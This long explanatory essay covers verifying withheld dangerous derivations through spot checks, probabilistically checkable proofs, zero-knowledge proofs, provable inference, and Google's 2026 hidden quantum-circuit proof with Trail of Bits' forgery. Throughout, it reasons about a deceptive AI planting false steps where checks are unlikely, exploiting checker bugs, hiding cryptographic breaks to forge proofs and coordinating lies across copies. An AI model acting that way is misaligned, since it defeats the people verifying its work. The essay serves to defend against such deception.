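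*Fast Cut-and-Choose Based Protocols for Malicious and Covert Adversaries* (Lindell, 2013) describes a protocol in which cheating succeeds only if every copy the bank runs is bad, whereas a majority was enough before. The custodian would have to make exactly the right copies bad, which amounts to guessing a coin toss for each one. With 40 copies, the chance of success is 2^-40, or about one in a trillion. Earlier protocols needed at least 125 copies for the same protection. A 2025 survey of secure computation, also titled *SoK*, adds that parties who run the same program many times need fewer copies for each run.

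The custodian has to write out every operation of the test in every copy, so the method works only for short tests. An attack that takes 2^61 steps is far too long. Cut-and-choose also fails for a single chain of reasoning, because forty copies of a flawed proof all contain the same flaw.

### Spreading one error through the whole text

A *probabilistically checkable proof* (PCP) is a proof rewritten in a longer form that a checker can test by reading a few random positions. The rewriting spreads any error across much of the text.

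A calculation with four steps, each an equation, illustrates the idea. For each step, write down the left side minus the right side. A correct calculation gives 0, 0, 0, 0. If the third step is wrong, the list might be 0, 0, 5, 0, and a checker who looks at one random entry finds the mistake a quarter of the time. Now call the four entries a, b, c and d, and put them into the formula

E(r) = a + br + cr² + dr³

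E(r) has one value for each r from 0 to 100, taken as the remainder after dividing by 101. For the correct calculation, all 101 values are 0. For the wrong one, E(r) = 5r², which is 0 only when r is 0, so the mistake shows in the other 100 values. Whatever the mistakes are, at most three values can be 0, because 101 is prime and the highest power in the formula is 3. Checking one value at random therefore finds an error at least 97% of the time.

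*Proof verification by polynomial fingerprinting* (Prunescu, 2026) applies the same principle to formal proofs by turning each line into polynomials and evaluating them at random numbers. This makes checking faster, but a computer still has to process every line, so someone has to give it the whole derivation.

A PCP avoids that by having the custodian write out the long table in advance. The custodian could cheat by filling the table with zeros, so they must also include data linking the table to the steps of the calculation. The checker tests those links with a few more random reads. Designing the links is the difficult part. Gay and Jeronimo (2026) explain in *Constant-Query PCPs of length O(n log n)* that random sampling may miss a violation at one position even when the text is in a proper error-spreading code. Their construction adds data that makes such a violation either show up at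 a fixed share of positions or break a rule that a few reads can test.

The PCP theorem, which computer scientists proved in the 1990s, covers every claim that has a reasonably short proof a program can check efficiently. *Limits of Approximation Algorithms* (2010), a set of lecture notes, gives a version for circuits in which a checker reads a fixed number of positions in the proof, however large the circuit is. An honestly written proof of a true claim always passes. If the claim is false, any text the custodian writes passes at most half of the time, so 20 independent repeats reduce the chance that a false claim passes to below one in a million. As with any spot check, the custodian must commit to the text before the bank picks the positions.

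Checking a proof this way requires making it longer. Let n be the number of gates and wires in the circuit that checks the claim. For about two decades, the shortest PCPs of this kind had length n times some power of log n. In November 2026, Gay and Jeronimo reduced this to a constant times n log n. For a circuit of a million parts, log n is about 20, but the constant may be much larger. Nobody knows whether a length proportional to n is possible. A fixed number of reads can also be enormous. In *Zero Knowledge for Free up to Linear Query Bounds*, Park and Fan (2026) hide even the content of the opened positions, but their checker makes at least 10^13 reads.

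With a practical PCP, the bank would learn little about the attack, since someone who reads 500 bits can learn at most 500 bits about the derivation beyond the fact that the claim holds. But a PCP needs a derivation in formal mathematics, so it can't be used to check whether a laboratory measured a toxin correctly.

### Steps too dangerous to open

In ordinary spot checks, the custodian may want to exempt the most hazardous steps. Suppose 200 of the 10,000 steps contain the core of an attack and nobody may open them. A deceitful AI can then put its false step among those 200, and reviewers will miss it even if they read the other 9,800. Keeping the list of exemptions secret hardly helps, because the AI wrote the derivation and can guess which steps people will find alarming.

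Auditing rules discourage exemptions. AUASB, Australia's auditing standards board, requires every item to have a chance of selection. Under GAO's manual, auditors who can't examine a selected item or test it another way must count it as a failure and consider whether the reason suggests fraud. A bank that adopted this rule would reject a derivation if the custodian refused to open even one drawn step, so the custodian should arrange for suitable reviewers before the draw.

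The custodian could instead open each hazardous step with a small probability and show the opened steps only to the most trusted reviewer. If each of the 200 steps has a 5% chance of being opened, that reviewer sees about ten of them. But a deceiver will plant a flaw where it is least likely to be opened, so opening half of the ordinary steps would not raise the chance of catching it above 5%.

A 5% chance of catching the flaw is weak evidence for one decision, but random checks are more useful against an AI that lies often. If an AI plants one such flaw in each of 20 derivations, the reviewer has a 64% chance of catching at least one, and the bank can then stop relying on that AI's other results. The trusted reviewer could also read all 200 steps, which protects much better against deceit but leaves one person knowing the whole core of the attack. For a single high-stakes decision, I would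 not replace that full reading with a random check.

 An independent test of the conclusions of those 200 steps would lower the stakes of that choice.

People, not the AI, should decide before the draw which steps count as hazardous. An AI that could label its own steps would label a false step hazardous to give it the lowest chance of being opened.

The Chemical Weapons Convention contains a compromise on a similar problem. It lets one state demand a short-notice inspection of another, under the rules in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*. To protect its secrets, the host may limit inspectors to a certain number or percentage of buildings, but the inspectors choose which ones. In exceptional cases, it may admit only individual inspectors to some areas. If the host closes or covers anything, it must make every reasonable effort to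 show by other means that the hidden part does not violate the convention, for example by lifting part of a cover or letting an inspector look in from the doorway. A custodian who withholds a step could have a similar duty to let the bank test the step's conclusion on sample cases.

The host can take up to 108 hours after the inspectors arrive to grant access, so the inspectors watch the exits and record the vehicles that leave. With documents, a commitment prevents the custodian from altering a step during the delay. The treaty's rules are thoughtful, but there is little evidence of how well they work in practice because no state requested such an inspection in the treaty's first 25 years.

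### What the opened steps reveal

Each check exposes part of the derivation, and the exposed parts add up. If ten banks each order a fresh draw of 5% of the steps, they expose about 40% in total (1 − 0.95^10). One draw whose outcome all ten banks accept would expose only 5%. The extra draws improve the chance of catching a single bad step, but with plain sampling that chance equals the share of steps that reviewers have read, so improving it means exposing more of the derivation.

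Dividing the steps among several reviewers limits what each one learns, unless they pool what they saw. Suppose ten reviewers each see a separate random 2% of the 10,000 steps, or 200 steps. Some steps will be drawn more than once, so together the reviewers see about 18% (1 − 0.98^10), or roughly 1,830 steps. If the custodian prevents overlaps, they see 20%. If all ten read the same 200 steps, they are more likely to catch a flaw in those steps, but they miss any flaw in the other 98%.

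How much this helps a rival depends on how many particular steps the rival needs.

| Steps a rival needs | Chance that one reviewer saw them all | Chance that ten reviewers saw them all between them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 18% |
| 2 | 0.04% | 3.3% |
| 5 | 0.0000003% | 0.02% |

Random opening protects a secret much better when it is spread over many steps than when it fits in a single step. If the whole attack depends on one idea, the ten reviewers have nearly a one-in-five chance of seeing it.

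The table also understates the leak, because reviewers see the conclusions that each opened step relies on. If every step relies on two others, a reviewer who opens 2% of the steps may see up to 6% of the conclusions, and ten reviewers together could see about 46%. The figure will be lower if many steps rely on the same few conclusions.

A capable AI might also fill in the missing steps. To test for this before any reviewer sees the derivation, the custodian can give an AI on an isolated computer a random 18% of the steps, along with the conclusions those steps rely on, and see whether it can rebuild the attack. If it can, the custodian should open fewer steps or use fewer reviewers.

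## Zero-knowledge proofs that a derivation exists

Spot checks reveal part of the derivation and can still miss a single false step. If the custodian can write the derivation in a form a program can check, a zero-knowledge proof avoids both problems. The custodian can then convince the bank that a working attack on cipher A exists while revealing almost nothing about how it works.

### What the checker may learn

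Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced zero-knowledge proofs in 1985. Like any good check, such a proof needs high completeness and a low soundness error. A third property, *zero knowledge*, limits what the verifier can learn, even if the verifier breaks the rules to find out more.

The definition relies on a *simulator*, an efficient program that is given the claim but not the witness. A protocol is zero-knowledge if, however the verifier behaves, a simulator can produce a record of the conversation that nobody can feasibly distinguish from a real one. The bank could therefore run the simulator alone and work out anything it could have worked out from the real conversation, so all it gains from the custodian is confidence that the claim is true.

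The bank can trust the custodian's answers because it chose the questions live and the custodian could not foresee them. Anyone can fake a record of the conversation with a simulator, which picks each question first and prepares an answer to fit. A rival who steals the record therefore can't tell whether the conversation ever took place.

### The colouring protocol

In 1986 Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson published a zero-knowledge protocol based on colouring a graph. A *graph* is a set of points with lines, called edges, between some of them. A *three-colouring* gives each point one of three colours so that no edge has the same colour at both ends. A three-colouring can be extremely hard to find but is easy to check.

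Suppose the custodian has a three-colouring of a public graph with 1,000 edges and wants to prove it without showing the colours. Each round has five steps:

1. The custodian shuffles the three colours at random. For example, every red point becomes blue, every blue point green and every green point red.
2. The custodian commits separately to the colour of each point and sends the bank all the commitments.
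3. The bank picks one edge at random.
4. The custodian opens the commitments for the two points at its ends.
5. The bank rejects the proof if the two colours match or if an opening doesn't fit its commitment.

An honest custodian always passes. If the graph has no three-colouring, any colours the custodian commits to must clash on at least one edge, so the bank has at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of catching the cheat. The chance of surviving n rounds is therefore at most

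(1 − 1/1,000)^n

About 27,700 rounds bring this below 2^-40, or roughly one in a trillion.

Unlike in an ordinary spot check, more openings don't expose more of the secret, because the custodian reshuffles the colours every round. The bank only ever sees two different colours in random order, which is what it already knew it would see.

The simulator for this protocol guesses which edge the bank will pick. It gives the two ends of that edge different random colours, colours every other point red, and commits to all the colours. If the bank picks the guessed edge, the simulator opens it. Otherwise it deletes the attempt and starts the round again. Each round takes about 1,000 tries. The finished record looks like a real one as long as nobody can see inside the unopened commitments.

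A custodian who could predict the bank's picks could use the same trick to "prove" anything. For example, if the bank chose its edges with Dual EC, someone who knew the secret number d might work out the later picks from the earlier ones and pass the check without having a colouring. The bank therefore needs to protect its random numbers as carefully as its keys.

### From colourings to any checkable proof

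Work by Stephen Cook, Leonid Levin and Richard Karp in the early 1970s makes the protocol useful beyond puzzles. Their work implies that any claim can be translated into a graph that has a three-colouring exactly when the claim has a reasonably short proof that a program can check efficiently.

The translation represents the checking program's simple logical operations on bits as a graph. It begins with a triangle of points labelled True, False and Spare, which must all have different colours. Each bit becomes a point with an edge to Spare, so it must take the colour of True or of False. An edge between two such points makes one bit the opposite of the other, and slightly larger groups of points reproduce "and" and "or". Edges from the output point to False and Spare force the program's output to be True. A colouring of the whole graph is then a record of the checking program accepting a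 valid proof.

A custodian with a formal proof about a cipher can turn it into a colouring of a graph and run the protocol. The bank learns that the proof exists and an upper limit on its length, because the bank can see the graph's size. The custodian can add unused points to the graph to make that limit less informative. Claims that depend on experiments or judgement cannot be translated this way.

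This method is impractical for real proofs because the work grows too fast with the size of the graph. A graph with 100 million edges would need about 2.8 billion rounds, each with fresh commitments to every point. Practical systems first rewrite the proof so that any error spreads through the whole text, as probabilistically checkable proofs do, and a few openings are then enough to detect it.

### Short proofs and virtual machines

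In 1986 Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir described a way to remove the back-and-forth between the custodian and the checker. The custodian hashes all the commitments and uses the hash to select the edges to reveal. A cheating custodian can't choose the hash, but can privately try new commitments until the selected edges don't expose the cheating. If a false proof has a 2^-40 chance of passing, that takes about a trillion attempts, which is feasible. Designers therefore aim for a chance of about 2^-128, which would require about 88,700 rounds of the colouring protocol.

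Anyone can check the resulting file at any time and be convinced that the attack exists. This is convenient for a custodian with many customers, but rivals can check the file too, and just knowing that the attack exists can save them years of searching. A custodian who wants to convince only one bank should use the live conversation instead.

Joe Kilian made the proofs shorter in 1992. In his scheme, the custodian writes a long proof, encoded so that any error shows up in many places, publishes only the root of its Merkle tree, and opens the few positions that the checker requests. Micali later used a hash, instead of the checker, to pick the positions. Modern successors include *zkSNARKs*, short for zero-knowledge succinct non-interactive arguments of knowledge. "Of knowledge" means that whoever makes the proof must have the witness. "Argument" means that the proof is sound only against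 provers with limited computing power, which matters when the prover is a powerful AI.

Early systems required engineers to translate each checking program by hand. A *zero-knowledge virtual machine* removes most of that work. Engineers compile an ordinary program into instructions for a simple processor and run it on the secret input. The system records the processor's state after every instruction, then proves that each state follows from the one before and that the program ended with a particular output. The proof identifies the program by a hash, so the bank can read the program and confirm that it was the one that ran, but cannot see the input.

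### Hiding a formal proof

If the derivation is a Lean proof, the claim becomes "there is a file that the Lean checker accepts as a proof of this statement". In *zkPi*, Laufer, Ozdemir and Boneh (2024) built the first zkSNARK for such claims. They tested it on about 2,000 existing theorems, half from Lean's standard library and half from mathlib, a large community library of mathematics. It succeeded on 57.9% of the first group and 14.1% of the second. Each zero-knowledge proof took at most about four and a half minutes to produce and was 240 bytes long.

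More than half of the mathlib theorems failed because the computer ran out of memory, at 64 GB. Lean normally checks a theorem by assuming that earlier theorems are correct, but zkPi proved each one from first principles. Lean's automated tools also produce needlessly long proofs. One small fact about true and false values took 4,060 inference steps with an automatic simplifier and 741 without it. Another fifth of the mathlib theorems used quotient types, a Lean feature that zkPi did not support.

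The 240 bytes hide the argument, but some facts about it have to be public. The checker sees upper bounds on the number of steps. It also sees the *inductive definitions* the proof uses, which are rules for building objects such as lists or trees. Definitions from a standard library reveal little. A definition invented for a new attack could reveal to a rival what kind of structure the attack exploits, so the custodian should rewrite the proof to avoid it. The axioms are public too, and the bank should read them, because a custodian could have added the desired conclusion as an axiom.

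A student project at MIT covered all of Lean by running an existing checker inside a virtual machine called SP1. In *microLean and macroLean*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tried it on three trivial theorems, including n + 0 = 0 + n.

| Method | Time to produce a proof | Time to check it | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Lean proof | not measured | 1 to 3 milliseconds | 3 to 61 KB |
| Virtual machine, without secrecy | 12 to 120 seconds | 0.06 to 0.15 seconds | 2.7 to 5.6 MB |
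| Virtual machine, with secrecy | 15 to 19 minutes | about 0.3 seconds | 4 KB |

The final step, which hides and shrinks the proof, takes most of the quarter of an hour. That step has a fixed size, so it would take no longer for a deep theorem. The first step grows with the proof, and for a serious result it could take longer than the final one. The students also wrote a checker for a much simpler language of their own, which proved the same three theorems with secrecy in 3 to 67 seconds. It could not handle a proof that the square root of 2 is irrational.

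Nobody appears to have published a faster way to check full Lean proofs without revealing them since May, but the slow last step may soon be unnecessary. *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* (Dalal) describes VEIL, a tool from the company that makes SP1. VEIL adds zero knowledge to one family of proof systems for about 3% more work, and Claude helped formalise its main theorems in Lean. If a Lean checker ran on such a system, adding zero knowledge to a two-minute proof would take about four more seconds.

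The MIT design also publishes a hash of the file containing the secret proof. Wang and colleagues do not describe salting this hash, so the custodian should add a salt.

A pass almost rules out honest mistakes in the proof, because a proof with a gap fails the checker. The formal statement may still not mean what the bank wanted. A deceptive AI could also exploit bugs in the checking software. Security researchers have already used bugs in one published checking program to forge a valid proof of a quantum algorithm they did not have. If there is a 1% chance that an AI can do the same to the bank's checker, the likelihood ratio is about 100, and a pass raises confidence from 50% to 99%. The protocol's one-in-a-trillion error rate is too small to noticeably change that figure.

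Secrecy makes such bugs harder to catch. When someone publishes a Lean proof that exploits a kernel flaw, others can replay it after the flaw is fixed and see it fail, but they can't replay a hidden proof. The bank should ask the custodian to run two independently written checkers on the same committed file, and to repeat the zero-knowledge proof whenever developers repair either checker.

Some universal claims need only a simpler kind of proof. To check whether a payment chip can ever approve a forged card, engineers can write a logical formula that has a solution exactly when some input causes that failure. They then prove that no solution exists by combining the formula's conditions until they reach a contradiction. For instance, "A or B" and "not A, or C" together imply "B or C". In *Scaling Zero Knowledge UNSAT Verification via Normalized Chaining*, Karthikeyan, Kharitonov and colleagues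 (2026) ran 510 examples through an earlier system that hides these steps. It certified 220 before running out of memory.

The first improvement grouped several steps into one line and certified 281 examples, but it revealed the number of steps in each line, which depends on the secret argument. Padding short lines and splitting long ones to exactly 16 steps each removed that leak. The final version certified about 62% more examples than the original system.

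### Secret exploits and secret programs

A custodian who claims that a payment server can be exploited has a simpler task, because the exploit is the witness. *Cheesecloth* (Cuéllar, Harris and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that runs a public program on a secret exploit, using a simulated processor with two extra flags. One flag records whether the run broke the processor's rules, and the other records whether a security failure occurred. The proof shows that the run followed the rules and that the failure occurred, without revealing the input that caused it.

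Cheesecloth has produced zero-knowledge proofs of real flaws in old versions of two graphics libraries and the encryption library OpenSSL. The OpenSSL flaw, known as Heartbleed, let attackers read private data from a server's memory. Leaks like this were the hardest kind of flaw to handle, because existing tools warn only that a program *may* leak. Suppose a function returns a secret bit if the bit is true and its opposite if it is false. The result is always true, so it reveals nothing, but many tools would flag it because the function computes it from the secret. Programmers can tolerate such false alarms, but a bank deciding whether to shut down a server needs proof of an actual leak, so Cheesecloth reports one only when the exploit certainly causes it.

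The statement being proved still reveals the program and the class of flaw. Madhavapeddy's experiment, in which an AI model wrote an exploit from a loose description, suggests these details may be enough to find some flaws, however well the proof hides them. For a familiar type of bug, the custodian should tell the software's maintainers about it privately and give the bank its proof in a live conversation.

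Sometimes the program itself must stay secret. For example, an AI might design a power grid controller whose code would show an attacker how to disrupt the grid. *Zero-Knowledge Model Checking* (Berrang, Giacobbe and colleagues, 2026) gives a way to prove that such a system meets a public specification on every possible run, without revealing its code. In one example, a network connection must never wait forever for a reply. The certificate assigns each state of the system a number. As the system runs, this number never rises, and it drops whenever the unwanted event occurs. Since the number can't fall below zero, the event can't recur forever.

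The proof hides the system, but the certificate is public. Berrang and colleagues warn that a detailed enough specification or certificate could uniquely identify the system, and the cryptography would then protect nothing. They leave how to avoid this as an open problem. Within two hours, their general method handled systems with about 4,000 states, and a second method, for programs built from simple linear rules, reached about two million. Two million states correspond to only 21 bits of memory, so the method suits small controllers and protocols far better than a bank's software.

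### Which side a powerful AI could break

The security of the colouring protocol depends on its commitments, and no commitment can be secure against both a prover and a reader with unlimited computing power. If a commitment hides a colour perfectly, the same string must be a possible commitment to each of the three colours, so a prover with unlimited power could find an opening for any of them. If the string has only one possible opening, a reader with unlimited power could find it by trying every possibility.

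| Type of commitment | A prover who breaks the mathematics | A rival who breaks the mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Only one opening exists | Still cannot prove a false claim | Can read the derivation from a saved record |
| Every opening exists | Can prove a false claim | Still learns nothing |

A cleverer protocol without commitments probably wouldn't help. In the late 1980s Lance Fortnow, and then William Aiello and Johan Håstad, studied proofs that stay sound and secret even against someone with unlimited computing power. Their work implies that if every efficiently checkable claim had such a proof, a hierarchy of problem classes that most experts believe to be distinct would collapse to its second level. This is strong evidence against such proofs existing for every efficiently checkable claim, though it does not rule them out.

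Some claims do have both protections, such as the claim that two networks differ. In Blum and Kannan's test of this claim, the checker already knows which network it renumbered, so it learns nothing new from the answer. A dishonest checker could learn more by sending a third network, but Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson found a version that prevents this.

Another exception uses two provers. In 1988 Michael Ben-Or, Goldwasser, Kilian and Wigderson showed that two provers who cannot communicate during the questioning can prove any efficiently checkable claim with both protections and without a hardness assumption. A bank could question two copies of an AI on separate, sealed computers. It would have to rely on the seals, because copies that managed to exchange messages could coordinate a lie.

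With a single prover, one side has to rely on a *hardness assumption*, the belief that some mathematical problem is too hard to solve. AI has made such assumptions less safe. *Some thoughts about Anthropic’s new cryptanalysis results* (Green, 2026) describes an attack by Claude Mythos on a signature scheme called HAWK, which Anthropic published in July 2026. In December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced cryptographic weaknesses that unreleased models had found, according to *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (ABC News, 2026). Both companies plan to change their own systems by mid-2027, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026). An unaligned AI that made such a discovery could keep it secret and use it to forge proofs.

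When an AI like that runs the proving software, the bank should protect soundness unconditionally and let secrecy depend on the assumption. People can also protect secrecy physically. If they hold the conversation in a sealed room and destroy the record, a rival who later breaks the commitments has nothing to read. A forged proof has no comparable remedy, because the bank has no sign that anything went wrong.

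The opposite choice, making the secrecy unconditional, is better when a human custodian must publish a proof about a pathogen and has no means of breaking the cryptography. Soundness has to hold only when the proof is checked, while the secret may stay dangerous for decades. Even if an AI wrote the derivation, it can't use a cryptographic attack to forge the proof if people run trusted proving software on the derivation. It would need a flaw in the checking program instead.

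Unconditional soundness also means giving up short proofs, because there are strong theoretical reasons to think that a proof much shorter than its witness can't be sound against an unlimited prover. The tiny proofs from zkPi and the MIT project depend on certain elliptic curve problems being hard. They also need a setup that uses secret random numbers, and anyone who kept those numbers could forge proofs. If the bank needs a short proof, one that relies only on a hash function is safer because it needs no secret setup and gives an attacker less mathematical structure to exploit.

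### Which model answered, and whether it was right

In November 2026 Anthropic and collaborators at several universities and companies released FlashProve, a hash-based zkSNARK for language models. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) explains that a provider commits to a model, then proves that each response came from it. This lets a customer detect whether a cheaper model gave the answer or an attacker altered it. The proof hides the model's *weights*, the numbers that determine its behaviour.

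The team tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta with 400 billion parameters. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives these figures:

- Committing to the weights takes about 39 minutes and covers roughly 16 million requests.
- One H100 graphics processor proves about 110 tokens (short pieces of text) a second.
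- The proof for a request of 1,024 tokens takes up about 19 MB, and an ordinary processor checks it in about 17 seconds.
- Proving takes 72 to 94 times as much processor time as running the model.

The only earlier proof for the same model took 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*. FlashProve takes about nine seconds when it handles many requests together. But Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, notes that each request can contain at most 1,024 tokens, less than two pages of English. The reasoning behind a new attack on a cipher could be hundreds of pages long.

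The team proved completeness, soundness and zero knowledge in Lean, and also wrote one of its two verifiers in Lean. Anthropic does not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all match, so someone has to compare them by hand, as Pogorelec notes. The proving software has not been formally verified. A bug in it can't make a correct verifier accept a false claim, but it could expose the secret weights.

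Two other systems from the same month do not yet guarantee secrecy. *Sable* (2026) produces proofs that are not zero-knowledge, and each one reveals a little about the model's weights. *Sable* estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal a closed model's weights, and recommends the system only for models whose weights are already public. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) aims to hide a provider's private prompts and the model's reasoning as well as the weights, which is closer to what someone withholding a dangerous derivation needs. One proof for a small model, with 0.6 billion parameters, took 450 seconds. Song has not yet constructed a simulator for that version, so its zero-knowledge property remains unproved.

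Even a perfect proof of this kind doesn't show that the answer is correct. If an unaligned model deliberately writes the false claim "cipher B is secure", FlashProve will still produce a valid proof that the model wrote those words. A Lean proof in a virtual machine, by contrast, shows that the theorem holds, regardless of which model found it.

Knowing which model produced an answer is useful even when nobody can prove the answer is correct. Suppose evaluators have found that a model is right about 90% of the time on questions like the bank's. A proof that the same model answered lets the bank use that figure to judge how likely the answer is to be right, as long as the model behaves the same way outside the tests. Without the proof, the custodian could have substituted a model that is right half the time.

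The custodian could also ask the right model the same question 100 times and submit the reply that suits them, or add a sentence to the prompt telling the model what to conclude. Each of those replies would come with a valid proof. The bank should therefore write the prompt and supply any random numbers the model uses, so that only one reply can qualify.

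## Google's hidden quantum circuits, March to June 2026

The best-documented attempt to publish a result while hiding its derivation began at the end of March 2026, when Google's quantum computing group announced a more efficient way to break the cryptography behind Bitcoin. People found the method, not an AI. Craig Gidney, a researcher in the group, had worked it out about a year earlier. In *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (2026), Gidney recalls planning to publish it openly, as he had with similar work, until others questioned whether that was wise. As a compromise, the group kept the method secret and published zero-knowledge proofs that it existed.

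### What Google claimed

A Bitcoin owner holds a private key, a secret whole number k. The matching public key is k × G, where G is a fixed point on a public elliptic curve called secp256k1. Anyone who can work out k from the public key can spend the owner's coins. The best known methods for ordinary computers need about 2^128 steps. A large enough quantum computer could do it in minutes with an algorithm that Peter Shor published in 1994. Nobody has built such a machine, so defenders want to know how large it would have to be and how long it would take to find k.

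Most of the work in Shor's algorithm goes into adding points on the curve. Google kept secret two circuits, or lists of elementary operations, that each perform one such addition. One uses 1,175 logical qubits and about 2.7 million Toffoli gates, and the other uses 1,425 logical qubits and 2.1 million Toffoli gates. A *logical qubit* is an error-corrected quantum bit built from hundreds of physical ones, so the number of logical qubits determines the size of the machine. A *Toffoli gate* flips one qubit if two others are both 1, and the number of these gates largely determines the running time.

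Breaking a key takes 28 additions. Each one also needs table lookups that cost 3 × 2^16 gates, or 196,608. For the first circuit, the total is

28 × (2,700,000 + 196,608) ≈ 81 million gates

The second circuit needs about 64 million gates. Both circuits need 16 more qubits for the full attack. Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, rounded these figures up to 1,200 qubits and 90 million gates for the first circuit, and 1,450 qubits and 70 million gates for the second. The best earlier design for speed needed about 200 million gates and roughly twice as many qubits.

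At 15 microseconds a gate, 70 million gates take about 18 minutes. The machine could do half of the calculation before the public key is revealed, which leaves about 9 minutes. Bitcoin takes 10 minutes on average to record a payment, so a thief might intercept a payment, work out the key and redirect the money in time. Babbush and colleagues estimate that the attack would need fewer than 500,000 physical qubits, about a twentieth of the previous estimate. They assume that a far larger machine can match the error rates of today's small chips.

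### Why Google withheld the circuits

Babbush and colleagues feared that publishing detailed circuits would give attackers a blueprint. Researchers who find an ordinary software flaw usually keep the details secret for a few months while the maker fixes it. Replacing the cryptography in a cryptocurrency takes far longer, because thousands of independent users have to agree on the change and then move their coins.

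Announcing the figures without evidence was also risky, because a cryptocurrency's value depends on public confidence and an unfounded claim that someone can break it could do damage by itself. A proof would let sceptics check the figures without seeing the circuits. In *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, Babbush and Neven (2026) added that Google had consulted the US government, and they urged other research teams to follow Google's example.

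### How the proof worked

Google wrote a public program for testing a secret circuit and ran it in SP1, the zero-knowledge virtual machine that the MIT students used for Lean. Ordinary computers can't simulate most large quantum circuits. They can simulate these because the circuits use a restricted set of operations, which lets the program follow one input at a time. The program did four things:

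1. It hashed the circuit and published the hash as a commitment.
2. It fed the circuit's own bytes into a random number generator to produce 9,024 test inputs.
3. It simulated the circuit on every input and checked the answers.
4. It counted the qubits and gates and confirmed that they were within the announced limits.

The proof aimed to show that the circuit is right on at least 99% of inputs. That is enough for an attacker, because if 1% of the points in the calculation are wrong, Shor's algorithm fails at most 1% of the time, and the attacker can run it again.

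A few days after the announcement, *Recommending Post-Quantum Native Design Under Epistemic Duress*, by the cryptography consultancy Symbolic Software, pointed out that the proof covers a single addition, not the whole attack, and doesn't show whether anyone can build the hardware. It also raises the question of how errors build up over 28 additions. In the worst case, a 1% error rate in each addition would make about 28% of attacks fail. A thief would then need more attempts, but the owner's key would hardly be safer.

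### Why the chance of a false pass had to be so small

A circuit that gives wrong answers on 1% of inputs passes all 9,024 tests with probability

(1 − 0.01)^9,024 ≈ 2^−131

If a bank chose the inputs itself in a live check, 1,375 tests would cut the chance of a false pass to one in a million, so 9,024 would be far more than anyone needs. But Google wanted to convince everyone with a single file, so the program derived the inputs from the circuit. As with Fiat and Shamir's method, this lets a cheat retry in private. The cheat can simply flip a qubit twice, which doesn't affect the circuit's answer but changes its bytes and so replaces all 9,024 inputs.

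A cheat whose circuit was wrong on 1% of inputs would need about 2^131 attempts on average. At a trillion attempts a second, that would take nearly 10^20 years. Smaller error rates are much easier to hide:

| Inputs the circuit gets wrong | Chance of passing all 9,024 tests |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1 in 2^131 |
| 0.5% | 1 in 2^65 |
| 0.2% | 1 in 70 million |
| 0.1% | 1 in 8,300 |

The tighter bound from the 3/n rule, about one in 3,000, assumes that the custodian gets only one attempt. If the custodian can keep retrying, the proof supports only Google's weaker figure of 99%.

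A public competition later showed how easy such retrying is. ECDSA.Fail, which the company Eigen Labs launched on 30 May, invited people and their AI agents to design smaller circuits for the same addition, and tested each entry as Google had. Entrants could add 96 operations that cancelled out, which gave them 2^48 versions of a circuit in which to search for one that passed. Long, Pender and colleagues (2026), in their paper *ECDSA.Fail*, classified 400 accepted entries and found that 19 consisted mainly of a new search of this kind. About half of the entries they audited combined a search with a real change to the circuit.

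These searches let imperfect circuits pass the official test. An adapted version of the leading July entry failed on 0.19% of 100,000 fresh inputs, and the original had a similar error rate. A circuit that fails this often would pass the official test only about once in 31 million attempts. The competition allowed approximate circuits, so the entrants weren't deceiving anyone, but a dishonest custodian could use the same trick.

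The remedy is to fix the circuit before anyone knows the test inputs. In a follow-up, *Efficient Record-and-Replay Arithmetic for Quantum Elliptic-Curve Point Addition* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026), the competition's researchers froze a repaired circuit and then tested it on 100,000 new inputs. The circuit passed them all, which gives 95% confidence that it fails on fewer than about one input in 33,000. A custodian could test a secret circuit similarly by publishing a single commitment to it and then drawing the test inputs from an unpredictable public random number, such as the result of a later lottery.

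### The forged proof of April 2026

About two weeks after Google's announcement, Keegan Ryan of the security company Trail of Bits produced a proof of a circuit that seemed to beat both of Google's. The circuit used 1,164 qubits, 8.3 million total operations and no Toffoli gates. Google's verification software accepted the proof. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* explains that Ryan had found bugs in the program that tested the circuit, rather than a better quantum circuit.

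The first bug involved the codes that tell the program which operation to perform. Valid codes ran from 0 to 17, but the program never checked that a code was in this range. It used each code twice, once to update the gate count and once to carry out the operation, and each time it looked up where to go next in a separate table. Ryan chose a code so large that the first lookup ran past the end of its table and into the second one. The program then carried out the Toffoli gate without counting it. The forged circuit really used almost 6 million of these gates, more than twice as many as either of Google's circuits.

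Ryan still had to design a circuit that added points correctly, and quantum circuits are hard to design because every step must be reversible. A Toffoli gate normally satisfies this rule by acting on three different qubits. The program did not check that they were different, so Ryan could name the same qubit, q, three times:

new q = q XOR (q AND q) = 0

This sets the qubit to 0 and permanently erases its old value, which no real Toffoli gate can do. Once Ryan could erase bits, he could build the addition from ordinary computer logic. His first version needed 1,288 qubits, too many to beat Google's smaller circuit, so he combined two known division methods to reduce the number to 1,164.

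The cryptography worked as intended. It correctly proved that the public program had run on some secret input and accepted it, but the program accepted inputs that were not quantum circuits. A count of zero Toffoli gates looks absurd, but Ryan could have claimed any number, including a believable 2 million.

The program that checks a secret input must therefore treat that input as hostile. Google's program had to process millions of operations, and its programmers probably left out some safety checks because each one adds to the time and computing needed to produce a zero-knowledge proof. Rejecting any code above 17, and any gate that listed the same qubit twice, would have stopped both tricks. An honest custodian would never submit such a circuit, so testing the program only on circuits from honest custodians would not have exposed either bug. An unaligned AI would have good reason to look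 for bugs like these and not report them.

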